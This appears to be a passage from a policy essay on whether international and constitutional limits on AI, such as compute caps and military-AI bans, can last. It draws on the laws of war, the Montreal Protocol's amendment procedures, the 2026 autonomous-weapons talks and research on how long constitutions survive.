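James Morrow tested a much larger set of cases in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), a draft of the book that became *Order within Anarchy*. The draft covers wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Morrow and his assistants paired each state with every enemy it fought and coded its conduct towards that enemy on nine subjects, including gas, bombing, prisoners, civilians and war at sea. Britain's treatment of German prisoners in a given war is therefore a separate case from Germany's treatment of British prisoners.

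They scored violations from 1 to 4 for both seriousness and frequency, then sorted the combinations into four levels of compliance. Of the 947 cases with evidence of their own, 41 percent showed full compliance, 32 percent high, 21 percent low and 6 percent none. "High" includes cases of infrequent major violations, so adding the two upper levels overstates how often armies complied.

Compliance depended most on what the rule covered. Rules on chemical and biological weapons were followed best, then those on ceasefires, war at sea, bombing, cultural property, the wounded, prisoners and finally civilians. According to Morrow, this is because soldiers cannot use gas unless their commanders issue it, whereas any soldier with a rifle can shoot a prisoner. When individuals can break a rule on their own, the enemy cannot tell whether a violation was ordered, and may retaliate for one that no government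 intended.

The coding also makes compliance with the limits on gas look better. The researchers recorded full compliance wherever specialist studies reported no use, and assumed that any state could have acquired such weapons. Some of the states recorded as complying may have had no gas and no interest in it.

Each side's conduct tended to resemble its enemy's. In 1,066 paired observations, the two sides' conduct was at the same level 54 percent of the time and within one level 93 percent of the time. Where both had ratified the relevant treaty, reciprocal responses were 28 to 162 percent stronger than in other cases. Democracies that had ratified also behaved better, even after accounting for the enemy's conduct, but ratification made little difference to how other states behaved. Democracies that had not ratified had the worst record, partly because they carried out most of the century's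 large bombing campaigns and there was no treaty on bombing to ratify.

Joint ratification was associated with the largest improvements in the treatment of prisoners, civilians and the wounded. For the four subjects that commanders control more closely, including gas and war at sea, both sides complied fully in 57 percent of cases where both had ratified and in 37 percent where neither had. Once one side broke such a rule, ratification was no longer associated with better conduct. These are correlations, and states may ratify the treaties they already intend to keep. Germany, Britain and the United States all broke the submarine rules despite having accepted them.

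Morrow also found that the daily risk of a first violation was highest at the start of a war and fell by more than half within a month. A state had about a 15 percent chance of breaking a given rule in the first month, over 30 percent within six months and over 40 percent within a year. Once the enemy had broken a rule, a state had about a five in six chance of breaking it too within five days. The data can't show that these second violations were retaliation, because both armies may have faced the same temptation at the same time. Still, procedures for explaining an incident would have to be ready before a war starts, since diplomats would have only a few days to prevent a reply.

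The failure of one rule did not usually cause the others to fail. Morrow looked for signs that states answered violations on one subject with violations on another, and found hardly any. In one exception, Japanese officers at Fukuoka beheaded seventeen captured American airmen in August 1945, less than two months after an incendiary raid had destroyed 22 percent of the city's buildings. But the general pattern favours several separate AI limits over one broad agreement, because the collapse of one limit would be less likely to release the parties from the rest.

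### Features that AI systems share

Scharre and Lamberth reviewed past successes and failures in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) to learn what made limits last. They asked whether a limit is desirable and whether it is feasible. Desirability depends on how states weigh a weapon's military value against its horror. Feasibility depends on a clear line between what is allowed and what is not, whether states can comply, whether they can check each other's compliance, and how many must agree. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) had also linked success to clear lines.

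Gas did well on most of these points. Soldiers hated it, its value to a mobile army was modest, and anyone could see when an enemy had broken a rule of "no gas". The submarine rules allowed the weapon but regulated each attack, so every sinking raised the question of whether the ship had resisted or carried guns. Morrow's figures give the argument for clear lines less support than one might expect. Where both sides had ratified a treaty, they responded about as strongly to legally doubtful violations as to clear ones, although he had only ten such doubtful cases.

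In the edition of their paper published by CNAS, a Washington think tank, Scharre and Lamberth point out that AI, unlike landmines or missiles, has countless civilian uses. They conclude that a ban on all its military applications is probably infeasible, but they think limits on specific applications may be possible. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre 2023) adds that governments can act now to make later agreements more likely to succeed.

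Rivals can count the data centers used for large training runs, as they could count battleships, but a compute cap would invite competition in whatever it left out, as the Washington treaty did. Rules on how soldiers use AI in combat are closer to the submarine rules. If an agreement requires human involvement in a military operation, the parties can dispute how much involvement is enough, and the enemy can't see whether a person or a program chose the target.

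A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons would have more in common with the gas ban. It would be total, compliance would depend on central commanders, and few officers would want to give up the decision. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of it. However, an enemy's gas attack was obvious within minutes, whereas a state that automated part of its nuclear command could hide the change.

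## Amendment rules and limits that go out of date

The Geneva Protocol's ban on gas needed little revision because its wording covered new gases as chemists invented them. A fixed compute cap permits increasingly capable AI as developers learn to get more out of the same computation. How long a cap stays useful therefore depends partly on its amendment rule.

### How fast a frozen cap loosens

Suppose several governments cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and never revise the figure. If training methods become 3 times more efficient each year, then after t years a developer under the cap can match a model that would originally have taken 3ᵗ times as much computation. After five years, the cap permits what once took 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order. If efficiency instead grows 6 times each year, the cap permits what once took 7.8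 × 10²⁷ FLOP. To hold capability constant, the governments would have to divide the cap by the same factor as efficiency grows.

| Years after adoption | What the frozen cap permits (3 times a year) | Cap needed instead | What the frozen cap permits (6 times a year) | Cap needed instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² |
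| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 7.8 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |

Nobody knows the rate precisely. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. Over five years, the cap would loosen by a factor of about 20 at the low end of that range and about 4,100 at the high end. A 2025 study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark scores and produced higher estimates, so a 6-fold gain each year is a plausible fast case.

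A low cap may loosen more slowly than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the past gain came from methods that help large models far more than small ones. A cap would also prevent the large experiments that researchers use to test new methods. But estimates of training efficiency mostly leave out gains from refining a model after training or giving it more computation when it runs.

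The governments could write an automatic annual reduction into the text, but they would have to guess the rate. If they divided the cap by 3 each year and methods actually improved sixfold a year, the cap would be 32 times too loose after five years. If they divided it by 6 and methods improved only threefold, it would be 32 times too strict.

Lowering the cap also makes it harder to enforce. A thousand data-center chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in training, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. A single chip could reach the five-year cap of 4.1 × 10²¹ in about four months, and the cap of 1.3 × 10²⁰ in four days. Inspectors who can find a data center may well miss one chip. As a government lowers its cap to keep it up to date, it gradually loses the advantage of regulating hardware that is easy to find, which was a main reason for capping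 computation.

### Who must agree, and who is then bound

Under unanimity, a change takes effect only when every party has accepted it. The EU's founding treaties work this way. Governments agree on a text, which all 27 member states must then ratify. One member's objection can therefore stop the others from loosening a limit, but also from tightening one that has gone out of date. Consensus is slightly less demanding. A proposal passes if nobody formally objects, so a government can let through a text it would not have voted for.

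Some treaties let a majority bind everyone. An amendment to the UN Charter needs the votes of two-thirds of the members and ratification by two-thirds, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. It then applies to every member, even those that opposed it. The members used this rule to enlarge the Council from 11 seats to 15 in 1965. The great powers accepted majority rule in the Charter because each kept a veto, and they would probably ask for one in an AI treaty.

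Under the default rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, and under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, an amendment binds only the states that accept it. Willing states can therefore move ahead without the others. This works badly for a compute cap, because a state that accepts a lower cap must comply with it while its rival may lawfully keep training up to the old one. Each would probably accept the lower cap only if the other did, so the amendment would again require unanimity among the states that matter most.

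Drafters can also make silence count as consent. A treaty body adopts a change and notifies the parties, and the change takes effect unless enough of them object by a deadline. Governments chose this procedure for the technical rules of their 1974 convention on safety at sea, after several sets of amendments to the previous convention never got enough acceptances to enter into force. A change to those rules is blocked only if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.

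The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a single objector more power. Its executive council can recommend a technical change to the annexes, and the change is approved if no party objects within 90 days. One objection sends it to the full conference. The parties first changed the convention's lists of chemicals in November 2019, when they added the Novichok nerve agents. The change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after attackers used a Novichok in the English city of Salisbury. The convention's general ban already covered any toxic chemical used as a weapon, so the delay affected declarations and inspections but not the ban itself. An AI treaty could copy this design by combining a broad ban with a list of systems that the parties can update.

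Under the 1946 whaling convention, an objection has a third possible effect, which is to exempt only the country that objects. Norway objected when the members voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling, so it could lawfully resume commercial hunting in 1993.

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have revised the limits on ozone-depleting chemicals more successfully than most other limits. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) restricts the production and consumption of substances such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments can change the figures in the protocol easily, but changing the list of substances takes longer.

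The parties change a figure by "adjustment", starting from expert assessments of the science and the available alternatives. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must try to reach consensus, but if they fail, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided they include majorities of both the developing countries and the rest. The decision binds every party without ratification by any parliament, normally six months after the UN circulates it.

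The voting condition was a compromise. Under the original text, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which favoured the big industrial users. The 1990 London amendment, published by UNEP, the UN's environment agency, replaced that requirement with the two separate majorities, so developing countries as a group can now block a change. By most accounts the parties have never needed a vote. The rule can still affect a negotiation, because a lone objector knows that the others can outvote it.

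Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol have taken effect quickly. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) records that the first ones, agreed in June 1990, entered into force in March 1991. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* gives ten months for those of November 1992, and its *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996) gives eight months for those of December 1995.

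The original text, reproduced in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), required consumption of the main CFCs to fall only to half of its 1986 level, and not until 1998. The cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise, so governments that wanted to keep using CFCs had to win that vote. The parties later used adjustments to lower the limit for industrial countries to zero from 1996, with exemptions for essential uses.

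Adding a substance requires a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment at one meeting in September 1997. The adjustments took effect six months after the United Nations sent notice of them, while the amendment needed twenty ratifications and took effect in November 1999.

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) took far longer. Industry adopted them as substitutes for CFCs because they do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties failed to agree on an HFC amendment in 2012, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on environmental talks. They adopted one at Kigali in October 2016, under the formal procedure set out in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024). The amendment entered into force in January 2019 and had 163 parties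 by November 2024, according to the industry page *Kigali Amendment*.

A compute cap could use the same division, with a vote to change the figure and a formal amendment to change what counts towards it. Even a vote might be slow for AI, because an adjustment needs six months' notice before the meeting and takes effect eight months afterwards. In those 14 months, a frozen cap loosens by a factor of 3.6 at the lower of the two rates above and by a factor of 8 at the higher. Developers would also look for substitutes outside the cap, as the chemical industry did, and the parties would need a formal amendment to cover them.

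The Montreal Protocol had advantages that an AI treaty might lack. Manufacturers found workable substitutes, the parties restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund paid developing countries' costs. A party that loses a vote can withdraw on one year's notice once it has been under the limits for four years. No party has withdrawn, but a great power outvoted on a compute cap would have a much stronger reason to leave.

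### Why unanimity gets harder with numbers

If each of n parties independently accepts a proposal with probability p, the chance that all of them accept is pⁿ. With p at 0.95, that chance is 0.90 for 2 parties, 0.36 for 20 and 0.001 for 128. For an even chance that all 128 accept, each would have to accept with a probability of about 0.995. Under a two-thirds rule, the proposal would have about a 98 percent chance of passing even if each of the 128 accepted with a probability of only 0.75.

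The assumption that parties vote independently leaves out several factors, some of which make agreement more likely. Allies tend to vote together. If the 128 parties voted as five blocs, each with a 0.95 chance of accepting, the chance of unanimity would rise to 0.77. The parties also rarely vote on a fixed text, since they can weaken it until nobody objects.

Other effects make agreement less likely. Some states are less willing than others, and when every state must consent, a proposal is no more likely to pass than the least willing state is to accept it. If that state has only a 10 percent chance of accepting, the proposal has at most a 10 percent chance of passing. A government that knows its consent is indispensable can also demand concessions in return. When several states share an objection, only one of them has to voice it, so if that state is persuaded, another may object in its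 place.

### The autonomous weapons talks of November 2026

The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva illustrated all of this. The convention has 128 parties, which decide by consensus. Since 2014, an expert group had discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. The previous review conference ended without a negotiating mandate after Russia, the United States and others opposed one, according to News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). The group's later mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* (2026).

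The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to their chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting (United Nations transcript, 2026). The coalition Stop Killer Robots complained that several states, including the United States and Russia, had tried to gradually weaken the text (Watson, *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»*, 2026).

Campaigners wanted the conference to order the negotiation of a binding protocol within one year (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations (WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Nearly 100 governments favoured talks on a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026).

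On the opening day, 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand, according to International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, but the consensus rule allowed a single state to block the agenda. The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. At 4:30 a.m. on 21 November, delegates agreed to two years of work towards rules that could be binding or optional (WUWM, *Killer robots*, 2026).

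Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses a weaker verb. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives it as "develop", and WFTV gives it as "elaborate". The experts will recommend whether the result should become a binding protocol. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing The Guardian, reports that they must work by consensus. Any party can therefore use the same veto again before 2028.

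The German agency dpa-AFX lists the United States, Israel, Belarus and Britain, as well as Russia, among the states with reservations about a binding treaty. Its report *ROUNDUP/Regeln für Killerroboter* quotes the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying, "Some people are hiding behind Russia." Reports conflict on some other states, including Germany. Antena 3 puts Germany among the opponents of new binding law, while dpa-AFX says that Germany wanted a binding treaty but signalled that it would accept less for the sake of consensus.

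In October, majority voting had allowed a UN General Assembly committee to approve a non-binding resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument. A News quotes the Red Cross as saying that 163 states supported the call.

The veto is odd because a protocol to the convention binds only the states that choose to join it. Russia and the United States could have let the others negotiate and then stayed out. They may have feared the stigma that a treaty can create even for non-members, or wanted to keep control of the wording. Either way, the consensus rule let them restrict what other governments could agree among themselves in that forum.

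Those governments can negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. Diplomats warned in 2021 that a ban would be of little use if the countries developing the weapons stayed outside it, and Russia's use of landmines in Ukraine gives that warning some support. But a two-year mandate without an agreed legal aim doesn't restrain those countries either, so by negotiating separately, governments would give up little except the chance that those countries might eventually sign.

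### Whether flexible terms help an agreement last

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that states can make an agreement last by making its terms more flexible. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), she models governments that expect to gain from cooperation but don't know how the gains will be divided. Under a rigid agreement, an unexpected change can leave one of them with so little that it withdraws. If the agreement expires or comes up for renegotiation after a set period, the parties can correct the division and keep cooperating. Renegotiation is a burden, so they should choose it when uncertainty is large compared with that burden.

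Her main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The superpowers wanted it to be permanent, but countries including Italy and West Germany were wary of a permanent restriction because they could not foresee how it would affect their security and civilian nuclear industries. The initial 25-year term gave them a trial period, and in 1995 the parties had learned enough to extend the treaty indefinitely. Koremenos later studied a random sample of agreements in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) and found that states were more likely to choose a limited duration when they faced more uncertainty.

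The argument explains well why states sign such agreements, but it fits AI less closely. In the nuclear case, uncertainty fell as the treaty aged. If AI keeps changing quickly, in year ten a government may know less about the effects of a cap than it thought it knew in year one, and a single trial period would not be enough. The parties would need to revise the agreement often, which is what worries the other side of this debate.

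*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), a paper on economic policy, is the classic statement of that worry. A government that can choose the best policy afresh each year will often drop a promise once others have relied on it. People foresee this, so they don't rely on the promise in the first place. Likewise, a state that expected its rival to press for a higher compute cap every year would have little reason to dismantle data centers or slow its own research.

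Some historical limits eroded in this way while the parties were still following their own rules. The naval powers used their escalator provisions in 1938 to raise the limit on battleships by 10,000 tons. The whaling commission, whose members could object to a quota or leave, set Antarctic quotas through the 1950s that many of its own scientists considered too high, and whale populations collapsed. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) argues that an escape clause helps an agreement survive, but that using it has to be burdensome enough that governments don't invoke it all the time.

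Much of the disagreement arises because Koremenos explains how agreements survive, while her critics ask whether the limits in those agreements survive. Suppose that an agreement with a rigid cap has a 10 percent risk each year of losing an important member, while one with a flexible cap has only a 2 percent risk, but its cap rises by half each year. After five years, the flexible agreement has a 90 percent chance of having kept its important members, compared with 59 percent for the rigid one, but its cap is 7.6 times the original.

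The Montreal Protocol suggests that drafters can get some flexibility and some protection against erosion by making limits easier to tighten than to loosen. A compute cap could fall each year by default. A simple majority could lower it further, but raising it would require a large majority that includes the main AI powers. However, a government that wanted a higher cap and could not get one would have a stronger reason to withdraw.

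### Changing the seabed rules by another treaty

States that agree on a change can also ignore the amendment procedure. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea placed deep seabed mining under an international authority. Part XI limited production and required mining companies to share technology. It also allowed a later review conference to change the system by a three-quarters majority, and the changes would bind every party once three-quarters of them had ratified. The United States and other industrial countries disliked these terms, including that other states could change their duties without their consent, and nearly all of them stayed out.

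By November 1993 the convention had the 60 ratifications it needed, almost all from developing countries. It was due to enter into force a year later without the states that had the money and technology to mine the seabed. Amending the seabed rules required action by organs of the new authority, which did not yet exist. Governments therefore negotiated a separate agreement on "implementation", and the UN General Assembly adopted it on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions.

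The new agreement went beyond implementing the old text by cancelling the production limits, the compulsory sharing of technology and the review conference's power to bind a dissenting minority. Where the two texts conflict, the 1994 agreement prevails. Any state that joined the convention afterwards accepted both texts together. Existing parties could sign under a simplified procedure that bound them after a year unless they opted out. Most of the industrial countries then joined, though the United States still has not ratified either text.

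Governments could get around an entrenched AI limit in the same way. If all the governments that mattered wanted a higher compute cap, they could conclude an "implementing" agreement that overrode the original, whatever the original's amendment article required. Conditions were unusually favourable in 1994, because commercial seabed mining had not begun and the developing countries wanted the industrial states to join. A party that firmly opposed the change could have kept to the original text and disputed whether the new agreement could replace it, so entrenchment would still give a determined minority some protection.

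## Limits entrenched in constitutions

Two centuries before the seabed agreement, American politicians got around a constitution's amendment rule in much the same way. People who want a limit to outlast the government that made it often propose putting it in a constitution, because that is usually the hardest law in a country to change. Constitutional limits have had very mixed results under pressure.

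### The Articles of Confederation

The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, took effect in 1781 and joined thirteen states in what the text called a perpetual union. Article XIII allowed changes only if Congress agreed to them and every state legislature confirmed them. Congress could not tax, and it soon asked for a 5 percent import duty to pay its war debts. Rhode Island blocked the first proposal in 1782, and a second failed in 1786 because New York would accept it only on its own terms. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend* notes that the states never amended the Articles.

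In February 1787 Congress called a convention for the "sole and express purpose" of revising the Articles. Rhode Island sent no delegates. According to Law & Liberty's *Sanford Levinson's New Constitutional Settlement*, nationalists led by James Madison moved at the start to propose an entirely new constitution. Article VII of the new constitution set a lower threshold for ratification, so that once conventions in nine states had approved the text, it would take effect among those nine. New Hampshire became the ninth in June 1788, and the new government started work in 1789 without North Carolina and Rhode Island. Rhode Island joined in May 1790, by 34 votes to 32, after the US Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with it.

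Madison defended this procedure in the *Federalist*, a series of essays in favour of ratification. He argued that the states had repeatedly broken the Articles and that, under the law of treaties, a breach by one party releases the others. He also thought it absurd that a state with a sixtieth of the population could decide the fate of the other twelve.

The unanimity rule had blocked a modest tax, but it left people who wanted a stronger government with no lawful way to get one. States could refuse the new terms, but those that did could not keep the old union going by themselves.

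### A clause with an end date

The new constitution contained an entrenched limit of its own. Congress could not prohibit the import of enslaved people before 1808, and Article V barred any amendment to that clause before then. Delegates from South Carolina and Georgia had insisted on protecting the trade.

Opponents of the slave trade tested the clause in 1790, when Quakers and an abolition society led by Benjamin Franklin petitioned Congress. The House of Representatives concluded that Congress had no power to ban slave imports before 1808. The clause left Congress free to restrict other parts of the trade, and in 1794 it barred Americans from fitting out ships to carry slaves between foreign countries. South Carolina, which had stopped imports under its own law, reopened the trade at the end of 1803 and brought in roughly 40,000 people over the next four years. Congress passed a national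 ban in March 1807, which took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the constitution allowed.

The end date probably helped the clause survive, because its opponents could get what they wanted by waiting. But the clause faced a fairly mild test. The states remained free to ban imports themselves, and nearly all did. Many slaveholders in Virginia also favoured a ban, since it raised the price of the people they sold to other states. A temporary AI moratorium could work the same way, although waiting is a much greater sacrifice for a government that expects a rival to overtake it in the meantime.

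### Articles that nobody could amend

When Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960, its constitution divided power between Greek Cypriots, about four-fifths of the population, and Turkish Cypriots, a little under a fifth. The president had to be a Greek Cypriot and the vice-president a Turkish Cypriot, and each could veto decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security. Tax laws needed a majority of each community's representatives. Turkish Cypriots were to have 30 percent of the seats in parliament and of the posts in the civil service. Article 182 listed the core of this settlement as "basic articles" that nobody could amend. Under a separate treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed those articles, and each kept a right to act to restore them.

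In 1961 Turkish Cypriot members blocked tax legislation to protest slow progress on the civil service quota. The two communities also quarrelled over separate town councils, and in April 1963 the constitutional court ruled against both sides. Its neutral president, the German jurist Ernst Forsthoff, resigned the following month. On 30 November President Makarios, a Greek Cypriot, proposed thirteen constitutional changes, including the abolition of both vetoes and the separate majorities. Turkey rejected them in December, and fighting broke out in Nicosia on 21 December.

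Turkish Cypriots then stopped taking part in the government. They say Greek Cypriots forced them out, while Greek Cypriots say they withdrew. UN troops arrived in March 1964. That July the remaining members of parliament merged the country's two highest courts, although the constitution did not permit this, and the merged court upheld the change, reasoning that the state had to keep functioning. The basic articles are still in the text, but the two communities have not shared power under them since. In 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military government, Turkey invaded, citing the treaty of guarantee, and the island remains divided.

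An easier amendment procedure might not have kept the peace, because many Greek Cypriots had wanted union with Greece and accepted the settlement reluctantly. A unanimity rule would at least have let the two communities change the basic articles by agreement, but Article 182 barred any amendment to them.

### Reinterpreting Article 9

American occupation officials drafted most of Japan's constitution, which took effect in May 1947. In Article 9, Japan renounces war and the threat or use of force to settle international disputes, and promises never to maintain armed forces. An amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of all members of each house of parliament and then a majority in a referendum. Japan has never amended the constitution.

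Japanese governments reinterpreted Article 9 instead. In 1954 they created the Self-Defense Forces, on the theory that it permits the minimum force needed to defend the country. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether those forces are constitutional. For decades the government's own legal office, the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, decided what the article allowed, and it held that Japan could not fight to defend an ally.

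Abe Shinzō, who became prime minister for the second time in 2012, first proposed lowering the threshold for amendments. He dropped the idea after strong criticism, then appointed a diplomat who favoured a looser reading to run the bureau. In July 2014 his cabinet decided that Japan could use force if an attack on a close partner threatened Japan's own survival, and parliament passed laws to match in 2015. In 2022 the government decided to acquire missiles that could strike bases on enemy territory.

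In November 2025 Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could meet the 2014 condition. Her Liberal Democratic Party, which wants Article 9 to recognize the Self-Defense Forces explicitly, won more than two-thirds of the lower house in February 2026. But the governing parties lacked two-thirds of the upper house, and an amendment would still have to pass a referendum.

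Article 9 of Japan's constitution effectively banned armed forces for seven years, but it has limited fighting abroad for much longer. Japan sent no troops to fight in Vietnam or in the Gulf War of 1991, and its governments cited the constitution when the United States asked for more help. American protection and a public that opposed war explain part of that restraint. If drafters entrenched an AI limit in equally broad terms, governments could keep the wording while gradually giving up the restriction, particularly if the executive interpreted the rule and the courts did not intervene.

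### Germany's debt limit

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, has restricted government borrowing more tightly since 2009. The federal deficit, adjusted for the business cycle, may not exceed 0.35 percent of national income. Parliament can set the limit aside in an emergency, as it did during the pandemic. Changing the rule itself requires the agreement of two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the states.

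In November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court enforced the limit by striking down the government's transfer of 60 billion euros of unused pandemic borrowing to a climate fund. The government lost money it had planned to spend, and a year later the coalition collapsed in a dispute over the budget.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine led Germany to amend the Basic Law in 2022 to allow a separate fund of 100 billion euros for its armed forces. By early 2025, German politicians also doubted that the United States would continue to protect Europe. Friedrich Merz, whose party won the election of 23 February, had campaigned as a defender of the constitutional debt limit, but within weeks he proposed to loosen it. Two parties likely to oppose the plan would hold more than a third of the seats in the newly elected Bundestag, enough to block it. Merz and his prospective coalition partners therefore recalled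 the outgoing Bundestag. After the Constitutional Court refused to stop the vote, the outgoing Bundestag passed the amendment on 18 March with about twenty votes to spare. The Bundesrat agreed three days later.

Germany's constitution no longer limits borrowing for defence and certain other security spending above 1 percent of national income. The amendment that made this change also allowed a 500-billion-euro fund for infrastructure and climate spending. It was passed by the required procedure and kept the limit on other borrowing, but it exempted the spending for which the government was under most pressure to borrow. A constitutional limit on military AI could be weakened in the same way if large parties came to see it as a danger to national defence.

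### How long constitutions last

These cases differ too much to support a general rule. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers a much larger set, 792 constitutions of independent states from 1789 to 2006. By 2006, states had replaced 518 of them and suspended 82, and 192 were still in force. A revision counts as an amendment if it follows the existing amendment procedure and as a replacement otherwise, so the US Constitution counts as a replacement of the Articles of Confederation.

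The average constitution lasted 17 years, and about half had ended within 18. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a later book by the same three scholars, finds that only half last more than 19 years. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton counted only 14 out of some 900 constitutions that had lasted a hundred years.

Elkins and colleagues used a survival model to estimate the risk that a state will replace its constitution in a given year, and how wars, coups, economic development and the constitution's own rules affect that risk. Defeat in war raised the risk by about half, and a coup more than doubled it. The estimate for defeat is less certain than the one for coups, because it was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the model left out the features of the constitution and the country. The risk was 43 percent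 lower where courts could review whether laws were constitutional.

Ease of amendment made the largest difference. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 percent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13 percent for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. If the risk of a constitution ending stayed constant, it would be about 0.7 percent a year for the first and 4 percent for the second.

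The measure of how easy a constitution is to amend is an estimate. The researchers first measured how strongly each kind of procedure was associated with actual amendments, holding other conditions constant, and then predicted each constitution's amendment rate from its procedure alone. They acknowledge that they did not adjust the margins of error for this second step. Good cooperation among politicians may also lead countries to choose easier procedures and to keep their constitutions, in which case the procedures would explain less of the constitutions' survival.

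A constitution's survival is also a poor guide to whether the limits in it survive. Presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia obtained amendments that let them run for another term. Elkins and colleagues count those constitutions as survivors, although the amendments loosened their limits on the president. Their example of a limit that held is Mexico's 1917 ban on presidential re-election, but Mexico amended its constitution in 1927 so that a former president, Álvaro Obregón, could run again. An assassin killed him before he took office, and Mexico restored the full ban in 1933.

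According to *The Endurance of State Constitutions* (Friedman, 2014), the later book argues that a constitution lasts longer if many groups took part in making it, if its text is detailed, and if people can adapt it. But the book recognizes the danger that too much flexibility would undermine the idea of a constitution as stable limits on ordinary politics. It also finds that constitutions written under foreign occupation tend to be fragile. Japan's, unamended for almost eighty years, is an exception.

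### Amendment culture

Ginsburg and Melton later doubted that the amendment procedure matters so much. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All* (2014), they argue that a country's "amendment culture" better predicts how often it changes its constitution. By this they mean shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable, regardless of the particular issue or how strong the pressure for change is.

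*The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend* cites one ranking that rates the German and Japanese constitutions as equally hard to change, and among the hardest. Yet Germany has amended its Basic Law more than sixty times, while Japan has never amended its constitution. Japan's referendum requirement explains some of that difference, but no proposed amendment has ever reached a referendum.

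No survey records such attitudes across countries and centuries, so Ginsburg and Melton used the rate at which a country had amended its previous constitution as a substitute. That rate predicted later amendments better than the amendment procedure did. Contiades and Fotiadou (2016), in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, object that a single number cannot represent a culture, which includes the habits of politicians and judges as well as citizens. The rate may also reflect rules rather than attitudes, because new constitutions often copy the amendment procedure of the old one. Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture*, avoided this problem by using surveys of national values, covering up to 128 constitutional periods in 54 countries. They found fewer amendments in societies that dislike uncertainty, though survey answers are only indirect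 evidence of why legislators vote as they do.

The dispute weakens the case for relying on a high amendment threshold. If attitudes matter as much as Ginsburg and Melton believe, the same two-thirds rule could make an AI limit almost permanent in one country and fairly easy to change in another, and the drafters could not predict which.

### Why powerful people obey a text

All of this assumes that governments follow constitutional procedures. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks why they do. A popular president with an army could ignore a clause that stood in the way of a war most voters considered necessary. The usual answer is that courts would stop the president. Levinson points out that this raises the same question again, because someone must then explain why people with guns obey judges, who have none.

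Madison also doubted that written limits would hold, calling them "parchment barriers." He predicted that if a rebellion alarmed the public, no written prohibition would stop the government from detaining people without trial. His remedy was to distribute power so that decision-makers would have their own reasons to respect the constitution's values. Levinson objects that Madison never explained why a powerful majority would leave that distribution alone.

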